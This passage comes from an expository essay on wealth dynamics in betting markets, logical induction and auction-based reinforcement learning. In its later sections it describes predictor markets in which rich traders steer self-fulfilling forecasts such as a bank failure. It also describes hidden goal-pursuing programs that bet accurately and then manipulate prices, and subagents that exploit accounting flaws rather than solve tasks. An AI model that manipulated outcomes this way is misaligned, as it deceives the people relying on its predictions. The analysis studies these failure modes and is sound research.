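The payoff function appears only on the left of the equation for marginal utilities. Beliefs and discount factors determine the right-hand side, and if that side grows without limit, consumption must fall to zero whatever the function's shape. The shape affects only how quickly consumption falls. If doubling a trader's consumption halves its marginal utility, as with logarithmic utility, a thousandfold rise in marginal utility cuts consumption by a factor of a thousand. If doubling consumption divides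 marginal utility by 16, the same rise cuts consumption by a factor of less than six.

Two traders can therefore have the same chance of survival even if their attitudes to risk differ greatly. As in the simpler betting market, how they use their wealth doesn't affect their survival either, as long as it doesn't change anyone else's supply. Of a trader's preferences, only patience still affects survival.

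### An accurate trader against a patient one

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6. One trader knows this and has a discount factor of 0.96. Another thinks the coin is fair but has a discount factor of 0.99.

| | Accurate trader | Patient trader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Discount factor | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Log of discount factor | −0.041 | −0.010 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.020 |
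| Survival index | −0.041 | −0.030 |

The patient trader has the higher index, so the accurate trader's share of wealth tends to zero and the price of a claim on heads tends to 0.5. From then on the market misprices the claim, even though one of the original traders knew the right odds.

If both traders have logarithmic utility, for example, each divides its bets in proportion to the probabilities it assigns and saves a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount factor. The accurate trader therefore consumes 4% of its wealth every period, and the patient one only 1%. The accurate trader wins money from its rival on average, but not enough to cover its higher spending. It would need a discount factor above about 0.970 to prevail.

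The patient trader takes over slowly. The gap between the indices is about 0.011, so the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the accurate trader's typically doubles every 65 periods. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has about a 30% chance of being ahead after 100 periods and a 4% chance after 1,000.

### When indices tie

A maximal index is necessary for survival, but it may not be sufficient. If two traders have the same index, neither has a steady advantage, and wealth moves between them by chance. For example, two equally patient traders might bet on a fair coin, with one giving heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Each head multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 1.5 in favour of the trader who leans towards heads, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If they start with equal wealth and 100 tosses produce 55 heads, that trader ends up with 58 times as much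 as its rival. Over an endless run of tosses, each trader holds almost all the wealth infinitely often, and the price of a bet on heads keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6.

An accurate but less patient trader can tie with both mistaken traders. If the mistaken traders have a discount factor of 0.99, the tie occurs when the accurate trader's is about 0.97. If all three also have logarithmic utility and start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has a third of the wealth whenever the counts of heads and tails are equal, 11% when one side leads by 10, and under 2% when it leads by 20. The lead tends to grow as the tosses continue, but the counts become equal again infinitely often. The accurate trader's share therefore keeps recovering, but the fraction of time it spends above any fixed positive level tends to zero, so Blume and Easley call such a survivor negligible.

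Holding beliefs between those of other traders is worse when there are more possible outcomes. Blume and Easley represent each trader's beliefs as a point whose coordinates are the logarithms of the odds the trader gives to the outcomes. With three possible outcomes, a trader whose point lies strictly inside the region spanned by the other tied traders' points is negligible. With four or more, the trader vanishes despite having the maximal index, because a random walk in three or more dimensions eventually stops returning to its starting area. Traders at the corners of the region survive, and Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, sums up the requirements as "much patience and extreme beliefs". These traders repeatedly hold nearly all the wealth, so prices may spend almost no time near the true probabilities, even if one of the tied traders is accurate.

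Traders with different discount factors tie exactly only by coincidence. Blume and Easley consider ties more plausible when the world is too complicated for any trader's model or when traders have different information.

### Traders who learn

If traders update their beliefs instead of keeping them fixed, and eventually learn the truth, their average inaccuracy tends to zero and survival depends on how quickly they learn. Blume and Easley compare Bayesian traders who have the same discount factor but estimate different numbers of unknown quantities. Each additional quantity adds about half the logarithm of the number of periods to a trader's total inaccuracy. With logarithmic utility, one unnecessary quantity cuts a trader's relative wealth to roughly a hundredth after 10,000 periods, and eventually to almost nothing. Selection therefore favours traders who assume more from the start, as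 long as their assumptions are true.

Survival is harder to analyse when traders learn and also have different discount factors. The 2006 article stated a condition under which such a trader vanishes, but Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to the theorem. The counterexample doesn't affect the index for fixed beliefs, which follows directly from the law of large numbers.

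Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare Bayesians with no-regret learners, algorithms that adjust their stakes to past results without assuming that the outcomes follow any fixed process. Regret is the gap between the logarithm of a trader's wealth and what the best fixed division of stakes, chosen in hindsight, would have produced. In their market, where traders reinvest everything, the logarithm of the ratio of two traders' wealth equals its starting value plus the difference between their regrets. A trader therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some constant. (Their definition of survival is stricter than Blume and Easley's. A trader's wealth share has to stay above a positive floor, so the two traders with the fair coin neither survive nor vanish.)

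Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as successful if its average regret per round tends to zero. The best no-regret learners meet that standard, since their total regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. But their share of the wealth still tends to zero when they trade against a Bayesian who starts with a finite list of models that includes the true one, because the Bayesian's expected total regret stays below a constant.

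But the Bayesian can lose this advantage if its best model is even slightly wrong. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6 and the closest model on the Bayesian's list says 0.59. The Bayesian settles on 0.59 and keeps losing about 0.0002 in log wealth per toss. A learner that estimates the probability from scratch falls behind at first, but overtakes the Bayesian after roughly 24,000 tosses and eventually drives it out. Small random errors in updating have the same effect, even if they average zero. Easley and colleagues suggest two remedies. A Bayesian can keep a little weight on every model, so that a discarded one can recover if conditions change, or it can switch to a no-regret method when its results fall too far behind.

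### Incomplete markets

If traders can't bet on every outcome, an accurate trader may be unable to profit from a rival's mistake. Blume and Easley construct an example in which two equally patient traders can buy only one asset, which doubles in value each period. The accurate trader knows this, but the optimist always expects the asset to triple. Both have a payoff function that makes them save more when they expect higher returns. With the example's discount factor, the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their joint wealth after ten periods.

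Saving helps a trader survive in this market, even when the reason for saving is a mistake. The payoff function also matters here, because it determines whether optimism raises or lowers saving. A trader with logarithmic utility saves the same fraction whatever return it expects, and Sandroni found that accurate traders of this kind have an advantage even in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley built a more complicated version of the example and showed that when the missing bets are added, the accurate trader survives and the optimist vanishes.

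Complete markets aren't necessarily better for traders, since they let those with mistaken beliefs bet away their future consumption. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare measure for comparing market structures when beliefs differ and uses it to argue that restrictions on trade can be desirable.

### Growing economies

The derivation relied on a limit to total consumption. Suppose instead that total consumption grows at a rate g per period, and that trader i's marginal utility is consumption to the power −γᵢ. The exponent γᵢ is the trader's relative risk aversion, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. The survival index then becomes

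sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) · g.

In a growing economy, selection favours low risk aversion as well as patience and accuracy. If total consumption in the coin example grows by 2% a period, the index of the accurate trader with logarithmic utility stays at −0.041. The index of the patient trader with a relative risk aversion of 2 falls from −0.030 to −0.050, so the accurate trader now wins. In an economy that shrinks fast enough, high risk aversion becomes an advantage.

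Blume and Easley point out that the same calculation applies when the future is certain, so risk is not really the cause. A trader whose marginal utility falls steeply has little reason to save for a time when it expects to be richer anyway.

Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* also derives an index from accuracy, patience and relative risk aversion, but with the opposite sign, so the investor with the lowest index survives. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs can't survive, though calibrations suggest they take an extremely long time to disappear. But if preferences differ even slightly, an investor who makes large, persistent errors may dominate.

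Errors can also survive when preferences are identical. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) study two traders with the same payoff function who disagree only about probabilities. The more accurate trader wins if either total consumption or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. If both can grow without limit, the outcome depends on whether forecast errors accumulate faster than risk aversion rises. Suppose that, at high levels of consumption, each extra unit reduces marginal utility by a fixed percentage. The logarithm of the ratio of the traders' marginal utilities still grows steadily, but this now requires only a steadily widening gap in units of consumption. If total consumption grows exponentially, that gap becomes a negligible fraction of the total, and the two traders' shares become equal.

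Kogan and colleagues also distinguish survival from influence on prices. Influence depends on how much a trader's share of consumption fluctuates, so a trader whose share tends to zero can sometimes still affect prices.

### Other kinds of preferences

In the standard model, one parameter determines both how much a trader dislikes risk and how reluctant it is to move consumption between periods. Recursive preferences separate the two. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) shows that, under these preferences, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive or even dominate for a broad range of plausible parameter values.

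QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* analyses two traders with the same preferences but different fixed beliefs about economic growth. An optimist holds more of the risky asset and so earns more of the premium for bearing risk, but the added volatility slows the long-run growth of its wealth. Optimism may also change how much it saves. Under standard preferences, these effects together always favour the trader with more accurate beliefs. They do not always do so under recursive preferences, where both traders can survive only if their risk aversion is greater than their reluctance to shift consumption over time.

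In an example economy, growth has a volatility of 2% a year, and traders have a risk aversion of 5 and a reluctance to shift consumption over time of 1. QuantEcon's formulas imply that a trader that overestimates annual growth by 0.1 percentage points drives out an accurate one, because the optimist invests slightly more in the risky asset and earns a premium on it. If the error is 0.5 points, both survive. When the optimist holds nearly all the wealth, it bids up the risky asset so far that a safe investment has a better expected return, and the accurate trader recovers by avoiding the risky asset. Moderate optimism is an advantage here because it leads a trader to take risks it would otherwise avoid.

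Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, doesn't protect traders in the same way. In Condie's model (2008), ambiguity-averse traders consider a set of possible probabilities and judge each investment by the worst of them. Blume and Easley report that such traders can survive alongside traders with accurate beliefs if the economy as a whole carries no risk, but don't affect prices. If the economy as a whole is risky and the true probabilities lie well inside their set, ambiguity-averse traders vanish.

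### Noise traders and the order of limits

Noise traders buy and sell on information that has no value. Bradford De Long and three co-authors argued in 1990 that these traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors because they take more risk. In a 1991 paper, they argued that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. Each would probably fail, but a lucky few would grow so rich that the group's share of wealth would rise.

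Blume and Easley reply that expected returns don't determine survival, for the same reason that the all-in bettor on the 60% coin goes broke. Suppose 1,000 such bettors toss separate coins. After ten rounds only about six have any money left, but together they are far ahead of 1,000 Kelly bettors who started with the same amount. After 20 rounds, the chance that even one of them has any money is about 4%. With an infinite number of bettors, some would always remain, and the group would stay ahead forever. Blume and Easley trace the 1991 conclusion to letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. In any finite market, the overconfident group eventually loses. They also note that trading doesn't affect prices in the 1991 model, so rational traders can't exploit the errors of a dominant group.

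The 1990 model fixes the number of noise traders, so it doesn't address whether they survive, but it shows that a permanent supply of them can keep prices wrong. An internal market that keeps admitting poorly informed subagents could have the same problem.

Costs can protect less informed traders too. In a model by Sciubba (2005), informed traders pay for their information, and uninformed traders still survive. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) reaches a related result with replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy spreads when it does better than average. In that model, whether imperfectly rational traders persist depends on how they and rational traders affect each other's returns, and on the difference between the frictions the two groups face. So selection can favour cheap methods over accurate ones. Blume and Easley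 had earlier criticised market modellers for often adopting replicator dynamics out of habit, without showing that wealth or imitation in real markets follows those equations.

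## Logical induction as a market of heuristics

Bets on a coin concern facts that nobody has observed yet, but a reasoner can also be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. The definition of π fixes its 87,653rd digit, but few people could say whether that digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this doubt, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Every theorem of arithmetic follows from the axioms, so a perfect Bayesian who was certain of the axioms would also be certain of the digit without calculating it.

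*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an internal market to give such statements sensible probabilities. The traders are heuristics, many of which do not model the world as a whole.

### Shares in sentences

Every mathematical sentence has a share, which is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the system's probability for the sentence. A slow "deductive process" adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to reach good prices long before the deductive process finds the proofs.

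A trader is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares each day. It can follow any strategy, with two restrictions. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the day number n, such as n² or n³. The amounts it trades must also change continuously with the prices.

Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, spending a net $2.47. Once the deductive process settles the first two sentences, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the three it sold. It still owes a dollar if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so its net worth is 53 cents if the conjecture is true and $1.53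 if it is false.

Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, so a trader's net worth may never settle on one figure. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore calculate it in every "plausible world", meaning every way of labeling sentences true or false that is logically compatible with the proofs so far.

### The criterion

Let Tᵢ be a trader's trades on day i, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the net worth of its trades through day n in world W. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

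If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. If the proof arrived on day 10, the trader would never have more than $4.50 at risk, and its profit would grow by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also exploit a market when none of its shares is ever individually proven to pay out. If the deductive process proves that at least one of two sentences is true but never settles which, ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A trader that could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market.

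The criterion relaxes an older test of rationality, which requires that no set of bets be certain to make the reasoner lose money. A logical inductor can lose money to a clever trader, but only a limited amount.

### Building the market

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. It lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy in time, that trader does nothing that day. Trader number k joins the market on day k.

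The algorithm then caps losses. It gives one copy of each trader a budget of 1 dollar, another a budget of 2 dollars, and so on. It scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than the copy has left in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has a finite worst loss, so at least one copy has a large enough budget to make all the same trades.

Next, the algorithm combines all the copies into one large trader, the "trading firm". The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so the firm's trade is

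Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) · (trade of trader k's copy with budget b).

No copy can lose more than its budget, so the firm can lose at most Σₖ Σ_b b · 2^(−k−b) = 2 dollars. But if any copy's profits grow without limit, so do the firm's, because the firm receives a fixed fraction of them and loses at most 2 dollars on the other copies.

The last step sets prices at which the firm can't gain. A rule could raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. Trades change continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm searches for a close approximation, at which the firm gains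 at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total gain then stays below 1 dollar, so neither the firm nor any trader exploits the market.

Without continuous trading strategies, such prices might not exist. For example, if traders bought the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, no price would balance their orders. With continuous strategies, the price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

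### How one heuristic moves a price

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. The deductive process can prove each case separately by running the program, which takes longer for each new input. One heuristic waits until a share in the newest case costs less than 90 cents, buys one, holds it until the proof arrives and then starts again. It never risks as much as a dollar, and each purchase earns more than 10 cents.

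If the price of the newest case fell below 90 cents infinitely often, this heuristic would exploit the market. (The formal proof uses a trader that buys gradually, to satisfy continuity.) The same argument works for 99 cents or any price below a dollar. In a logical inductor, the price of case n on day n must therefore approach a dollar, even if that case won't be proved for centuries.

The heuristic's profit comes from other traders. At any price well between 0 and 1, the firm's purchases and sales nearly cancel, so other traders in the firm have sold the shares that the heuristic bought. Those sellers lose money and can bet less on the next case. The earlier market of Kelly bettors roughly illustrates this, though traders in a logical inductor need not bet that way. Suppose the heuristic starts with 1% of the wealth and gives each case a probability of 99%, while everyone else gives it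 50%. The price starts at about 50 cents and rises to 62 cents after five correct cases, 94 cents after ten and 99 cents after fifteen. By then the heuristic holds over 99% of the wealth, but a new share earns it only about a cent.

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function gives a time by which each theorem's price will be close to 1, because a program could use that function to decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible. They present the algorithm as a theoretical model and don't intend it for practical use.

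### Specialists and complete world models

In a standard Bayesian mixture, every hypothesis must assign a probability to every possible observation. Solomonoff induction, an idealised example, combines all computable predictors and gives simpler ones more weight. A trader in a logical inductor can ignore most sentences and can trade others without assigning them probabilities. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of a dollar without knowing what the sentence means.

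In *towards a formal scientific epistemology*, Richard Ngo compares traders to scientific theories, which also cover limited domains and can be right at the same time. A commenter on the essay gives the example of the law of conservation of energy, which implies nothing about the half-life of tritium.

Specialists can last because a trader that declines to bet keeps its share of the wealth, just as it would if it agreed with the market price. A trader that bets only on claims about prime numbers and one that bets only on claims about geometry never bet against each other, so neither takes the other's wealth.

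They would fare worse as hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture. Suppose each assigns 90% probability to true sentences in its own field and 50% to those in the other. Every true sentence about geometry then multiplies the odds in favour of the geometry hypothesis by 1.8. After 20 in a row, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 127,000, and the mixture makes almost no use of what the other hypothesis gets right about primes. A logical inductor avoids this loss because a combination of specialists can set good prices even if no single trader has a good model of everything.

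A trader specializing in a subject that rarely comes up survives only if it loses no wealth while it waits. The kind of rent that eliminated the foraging robot's predator subagent would eliminate this trader too.

### What the theorems imply about wealth

The theorems are about prices and don't show which traders end up rich. They show, for example, that the price of every sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a higher one. They also show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

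The construction limits the copies' total wealth. When each copy's money is multiplied by its weight in the firm, the total starts at 2 dollars and can never exceed 3. Within that limit, one trader could hold nearly everything, or wealth could be spread over thousands of specialists. The starting weights are largely arbitrary, because the proof works for any ordering of the traders. A commenter on Ngo's essay concludes that wealth has little conceptual importance in logical induction. The algorithm never stops running a trader for being poor, so wealth doesn't reduce computation either.

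Ngo would like a proof that almost all wealth eventually goes to traders with a particular kind of strategy, such as Kelly betting. He also doubts that wealth measures truth. A mostly true theory's wealth could be split among many slightly different versions, each just as true but much poorer. A contrarian that was right when the consensus was wrong could be richer than a conformist that made fewer mistakes overall.

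Blume and Easley's survival results don't fill this gap, because traders in a logical inductor consume nothing and the criterion doesn't depend on how fast they profit. A trader that earned one cent a century at no risk would count as exploiting the market, just like one that earned a million dollars a day.

### Goals in a market that pays only for prediction

Unlike in Ngo's model of value formation, wealth in a logical inductor doesn't give traders votes on values. If the market only predicts theorems, a trader can do little to further a goal, because bets can't change which mathematical sentences are true. But bets can affect whether sentences about the market's own prices are true. For example, "The price of this sentence today is above 50 cents" is true if the price is high and false if it is low. A price near $1 or near $0 would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't decide between them.

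The same problem appears in the outside world if people act on the predictions. Abram Demski explored it in a parable about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine for predicting anything. Suppose depositors can see a market's probability that their bank will fail this month. If it is below 50%, they leave their money in and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. Otherwise, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Predictions of 5% and 99% are both self-fulfilling.

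Suppose this market works like the market of Kelly bettors, and everyone else predicts a 5% chance that the bank fails. A trader with 1% of the wealth would raise the price only to about 6% by predicting 99%. The depositors would stay calm and the trader would probably lose nearly everything, so it does better to agree with the others. A trader with 60% of the wealth can raise the price to 61% with the same prediction. The depositors then withdraw their money, the bank almost certainly fails, and the trader's share of the wealth rises to about 97%, whereas it would have stayed at 60% if the trader had agreed with the others.

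Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* analyses a similar market, in which traders receive scores for accuracy and the published prediction is a weighted average of theirs. If every trader has a small weight, its score depends almost entirely on its accuracy, and the market's equilibrium is close to a self-fulfilling prediction. Small traders therefore have little reason to manipulate the outcome. But successful traders in a betting market tend to grow, so a market that starts with only small traders may later have large ones.

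Small traders can still end up at a harmful prediction. In Treutlein and Hudson's analysis, the starting point and the search procedure determine which self-fulfilling prediction a system reaches. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* points out that repeated use of a predictor could move it step by step towards a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose that when the forecast chance of a toy selling out is p, the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.7p. A forecast of 10% produces a chance of 27%. If the next forecast is 27%, the chance becomes 39%. Because each forecast corrects the previous one, the forecasts approach 67% without any trader aiming to make the toy sell out.

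A manipulator profits most from an outcome that others think unlikely. Shares that pay out if the bank fails are cheap at 5 cents, but buying them yields no profit once everyone expects the failure. A single predictor that chose its forecasts to maximise its own accuracy would instead favour whichever outcome is easier to predict. It too would favour the bank's failure, because its average logarithmic loss would be about 0.20 nats if it forecast 5% and 0.06 nats if it forecast 99%.

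The trader that profits from the collapse may have no goal and just follow a betting rule that happens to make money. But the efficiently computable traders also include programs that bet accurately for years, then use their wealth to move a price and so bring about an outcome they were written to pursue. A market that rewards only accurate prediction can therefore still allow traders to pursue goals, because they lose nothing on a bet that makes itself come true.

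Traders may also have influence outside the market. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who can bet on a vote and help decide it.

### Why the market can't simply choose actions

A system could try to use such a market to make decisions. Traders would bet on how much reward each action would bring, and the system would take the action with the highest predicted reward. Nobody can observe the reward an untaken action would have brought, so traders who bet on it would get their stakes back.

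In the *5 and 10* problem, a system that prefers more money chooses between 5 dollars and 10 dollars, and it can wrongly choose the 5. In one version, it does so because it reasons that, since it always maximises money, choosing the 5 would mean that the 5 was worth more.

A market can reach the same result if a mistaken trader starts with most of the money. Suppose this trader bets that taking the 5 would bring 5 dollars and taking the 10 would bring nothing. The system takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, and its bets about the 10 are void because the system didn't take the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. A poorer trader with a more accurate estimate for the 10 can bet against the first, but those bets are void too, so the poorer trader never earns enough to correct the price. The system can keep taking the 5 forever and still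 satisfy the logical induction criterion.

Garrabrant treats this trap as a problem, but a commenter on Ngo's essay sees it as evidence that logical inductors can have strong built-in biases. To an observer, the system would seem to value the smaller sum, solely because of how wealth was distributed at the start.

Void bets also give informed traders a reason to mislead. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no interest in the decision can profit by causing a worse one. For example, suppose project A has an 80% chance of success and a market price of 79%, while project B has a 60% chance and a market price of 10%. If the trader corrects both prices, the system chooses A and the trader earns almost nothing. If the trader instead pushes A down to 50% and B up to 60%, the system chooses B. The misleading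 bet on A is then void, and the trader profits from the large correction to B.

If the system took a random action in, say, 1% of rounds, the rich trader would lose money on its false claim about the 10 dollars, and the price would eventually improve. But a random action could be disastrous, and its result may differ from that of choosing the same action deliberately. Suppose a partner cooperates whenever it expects cooperation. A random betrayal surprises the partner and earns a high reward, so the market learns that betrayal is profitable. Once the system betrays regularly, the partner anticipates it and stops cooperating. Boundedly rational inductive agents (BRIAs), a proposed remedy, test hypotheses about how to act by following their recommendations and checking whether the promised rewards arrive.

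## Auctions in which wealth buys control of actions

A bet about an action that the system never takes never pays out, so a prediction market can keep favouring a bad action. In an action auction, subagents bid wealth for the right to choose the system's next action, and the winner then gains or loses wealth depending on the results. But a reward often arrives only after many actions by different subagents. Most designs distribute it among them through the chain of payments from the foraging-robot example, in which each subagent pays the one that acted before it.

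### Passing rewards backwards

The oldest of these auctions is the bucket brigade, which John Holland published in 1985. Its subagents are rules, each with a condition and an action. As Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe it in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, the rules whose conditions match the current situation bid amounts that depend on their wealth. The highest bidders act, and they pay the rules that set up the situation. New rules replace those that go bankrupt.

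Suppose rules A, B and C must act in that order, C's action brings in 10 units, and each rule bids 10% of its wealth. All three start with nothing. After the first run, C has 10 units. In the second run, C pays B 1 unit. In the third, C pays B 1.9 units and B pays A 0.1. Rule A now has some wealth, although it never receives a reward from outside. As the runs continue, each rule's wealth approaches 100 units and each bid approaches 10, the full value of the reward.

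Holland's design let several rules act at once and share any reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule could then profit just by being active when a reward arrived, even if its action did harm. The design also didn't conserve money, so money could appear from nothing and cause inflation.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 designs fixed the second flaw by letting new money enter only as outside reward. His subagents could also build and modify one another. But as Kwee and colleagues note, property rights were loose, so a subagent could take another's money and use it in ways that didn't help the system. In his later neural bucket brigade, the money was the connection strengths in a neural network, so every payment changed how the network behaved.

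### The Hayek Machine

Eric Baum's Hayek Machine sells the whole world to one subagent at a time. Only the owner can act on the world, collect rewards from it and sell it. In the version by Baum and Durdanovic, each subagent is a short program that simulates its own action and estimates the value of the result. It bids the smaller of that estimate and its entire wealth. An owner can keep the world at no cost by outbidding the other subagents, because it pays itself.

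These rules are meant to align each subagent's profit with the system's. A newcomer has to outbid the best current subagent, so it can profit only if its action makes the world worth more to the next buyer or brings in more reward. Subagents that pay too much go broke. Subagents with more than ten times the standard starting sum produce mutated copies, give each copy the starting sum and receive about a tenth of its profits. All subagents pay a small tax on computation, and the system deletes any whose wealth falls below the starting sum.

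Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on a block-stacking problem. It had to reproduce the colours of one stack by moving blocks, one at a time, among three others, and then declare that it had finished. It received no reward for partial progress. Baum's first version, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, had needed such rewards to solve large problems. Training began with a single block and moved on to taller stacks as the machine improved. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block goals, while competing methods solved problems with goals of at most eight blocks.

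The population that achieved this had more than 1,000 subagents of three types. "Cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, "stackers" added blocks to it, and "closers" declared the problem finished. Nobody had programmed this division of labour, but the machine had a built-in function that counted the correct blocks, and most bids rose in proportion to that count. Without the function, the machine evolved an approximation and solved problems of about 50 blocks. With an extra instruction that made random choices, it evolved the exact function, but this version ran so slowly that after a week the machine could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

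Baum and Durdanovic also tested what happened when they broke their own rules. When they left any way to create money inside the system, the subagents exploited it instead of solving the problem. When money drained away too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. When they picked winners at random, with odds proportional to their bids, no run got past six blocks. Subagents survive in such an economy by bringing in money in any way the rules allow, so a flaw in the accounting can change what the whole system pursues.

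The results were hard to repeat. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version with a few changes and found that it typically stalled at stacks of five blocks. When they installed five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution, the system built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. Progress slowed sharply once they allowed new subagents, probably because newcomers always outbid the existing ones and disrupted a working solution.

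Kwee and colleagues had more success with a small maze that required one bit of memory. The population grew to more than 1,000 subagents and then shrank to eight. The survivors' bids all converged to 100, the value of the reward, but their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951. Once bids reach the full value of the reward, each subagent pays as much as it receives, so its wealth mostly reflects earlier profits. A subagent's wealth in an action auction can therefore be a poor guide to its current usefulness.

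### Honest bids

None of these designs had a proof that the subagents' bidding would lead the whole system to the best actions. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) proved this for a modified auction. The ideal bid is the action's Q-value, the long-run reward that Q-learning estimates. If every subagent bids this amount, the subagent with the best action always bids highest.

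In an ordinary auction, where the winner pays its own bid, a subagent has a reason to bid less than control is worth to it. If control is worth 8 units to it and its rival bids 5, it does best to bid just over 5. Chang and colleagues therefore use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A subagent that lowers its bid can't reduce the price it would pay if it won, only its chance of winning, so each subagent does best by bidding what control is worth to it.

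The worth of controlling an action depends on what the next buyer will pay. Chang and colleagues prove that bidding the Q-value is a Nash equilibrium, so no subagent can gain by changing its bid while the others keep theirs. The proof doesn't guarantee that subagents will learn to bid this way.

In a Vickrey auction, the buyer can pay less than the seller is credited with. If the top bids are 8 and 5, the buyer pays 5 but the seller is credited with the winning bid of 8, which creates 3 units of wealth from nothing. This gap can contribute to a bubble in which subagents pay for inflated resale prices instead of real rewards. Chang and colleagues close the gap by giving every subagent an identical copy, which makes the top two bids equal.

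Their subagents can bid any amount, regardless of past earnings. This removes any advantage of being rich, but it also means that losing wealth doesn't limit a subagent that bids far too much.

### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define what it means for an agent with limited computing power to learn to choose well. In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, gives an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory avoids the problem of judging untaken actions by assigning rewards only to the options the agent takes.

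The agent considers a list of hypotheses about how to act, which serve as the subagents. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) must meet two conditions.

The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. Its average overestimation after T rounds is

(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ),

and any positive part of this has to shrink to zero as T grows. An agent could meet this condition while choosing badly, for instance by always estimating zero.

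The second condition, coverage, prevents this. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. To justify repeated rejections, the agent has to test the hypothesis by taking the options it recommends. The hypothesis's record is

Σ (rₜ − hₜ),

where the sum runs over the test rounds so far. The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely many times, or if the record in the rounds of rejection falls without limit. An agent that always estimated 1 would meet this condition too, since no hypothesis could promise more, but it would break the first one unless its rewards were perfect.

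Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate how the conditions work together with a bet on π. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment xₜ or a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π (0 or 1). The digit is too hard to calculate, and no feasible method predicts it better than a coin toss. A sensible agent would take the bet when xₜ is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. Its record stays at zero no matter how often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ.

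Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record gains about 0.01 per test and can't fall without limit. The agent eventually has to estimate at least 0.49. The same argument works for any promise below 0.5, so in the limit the agent's estimate must be at least the larger of 0.5 and xₜ.

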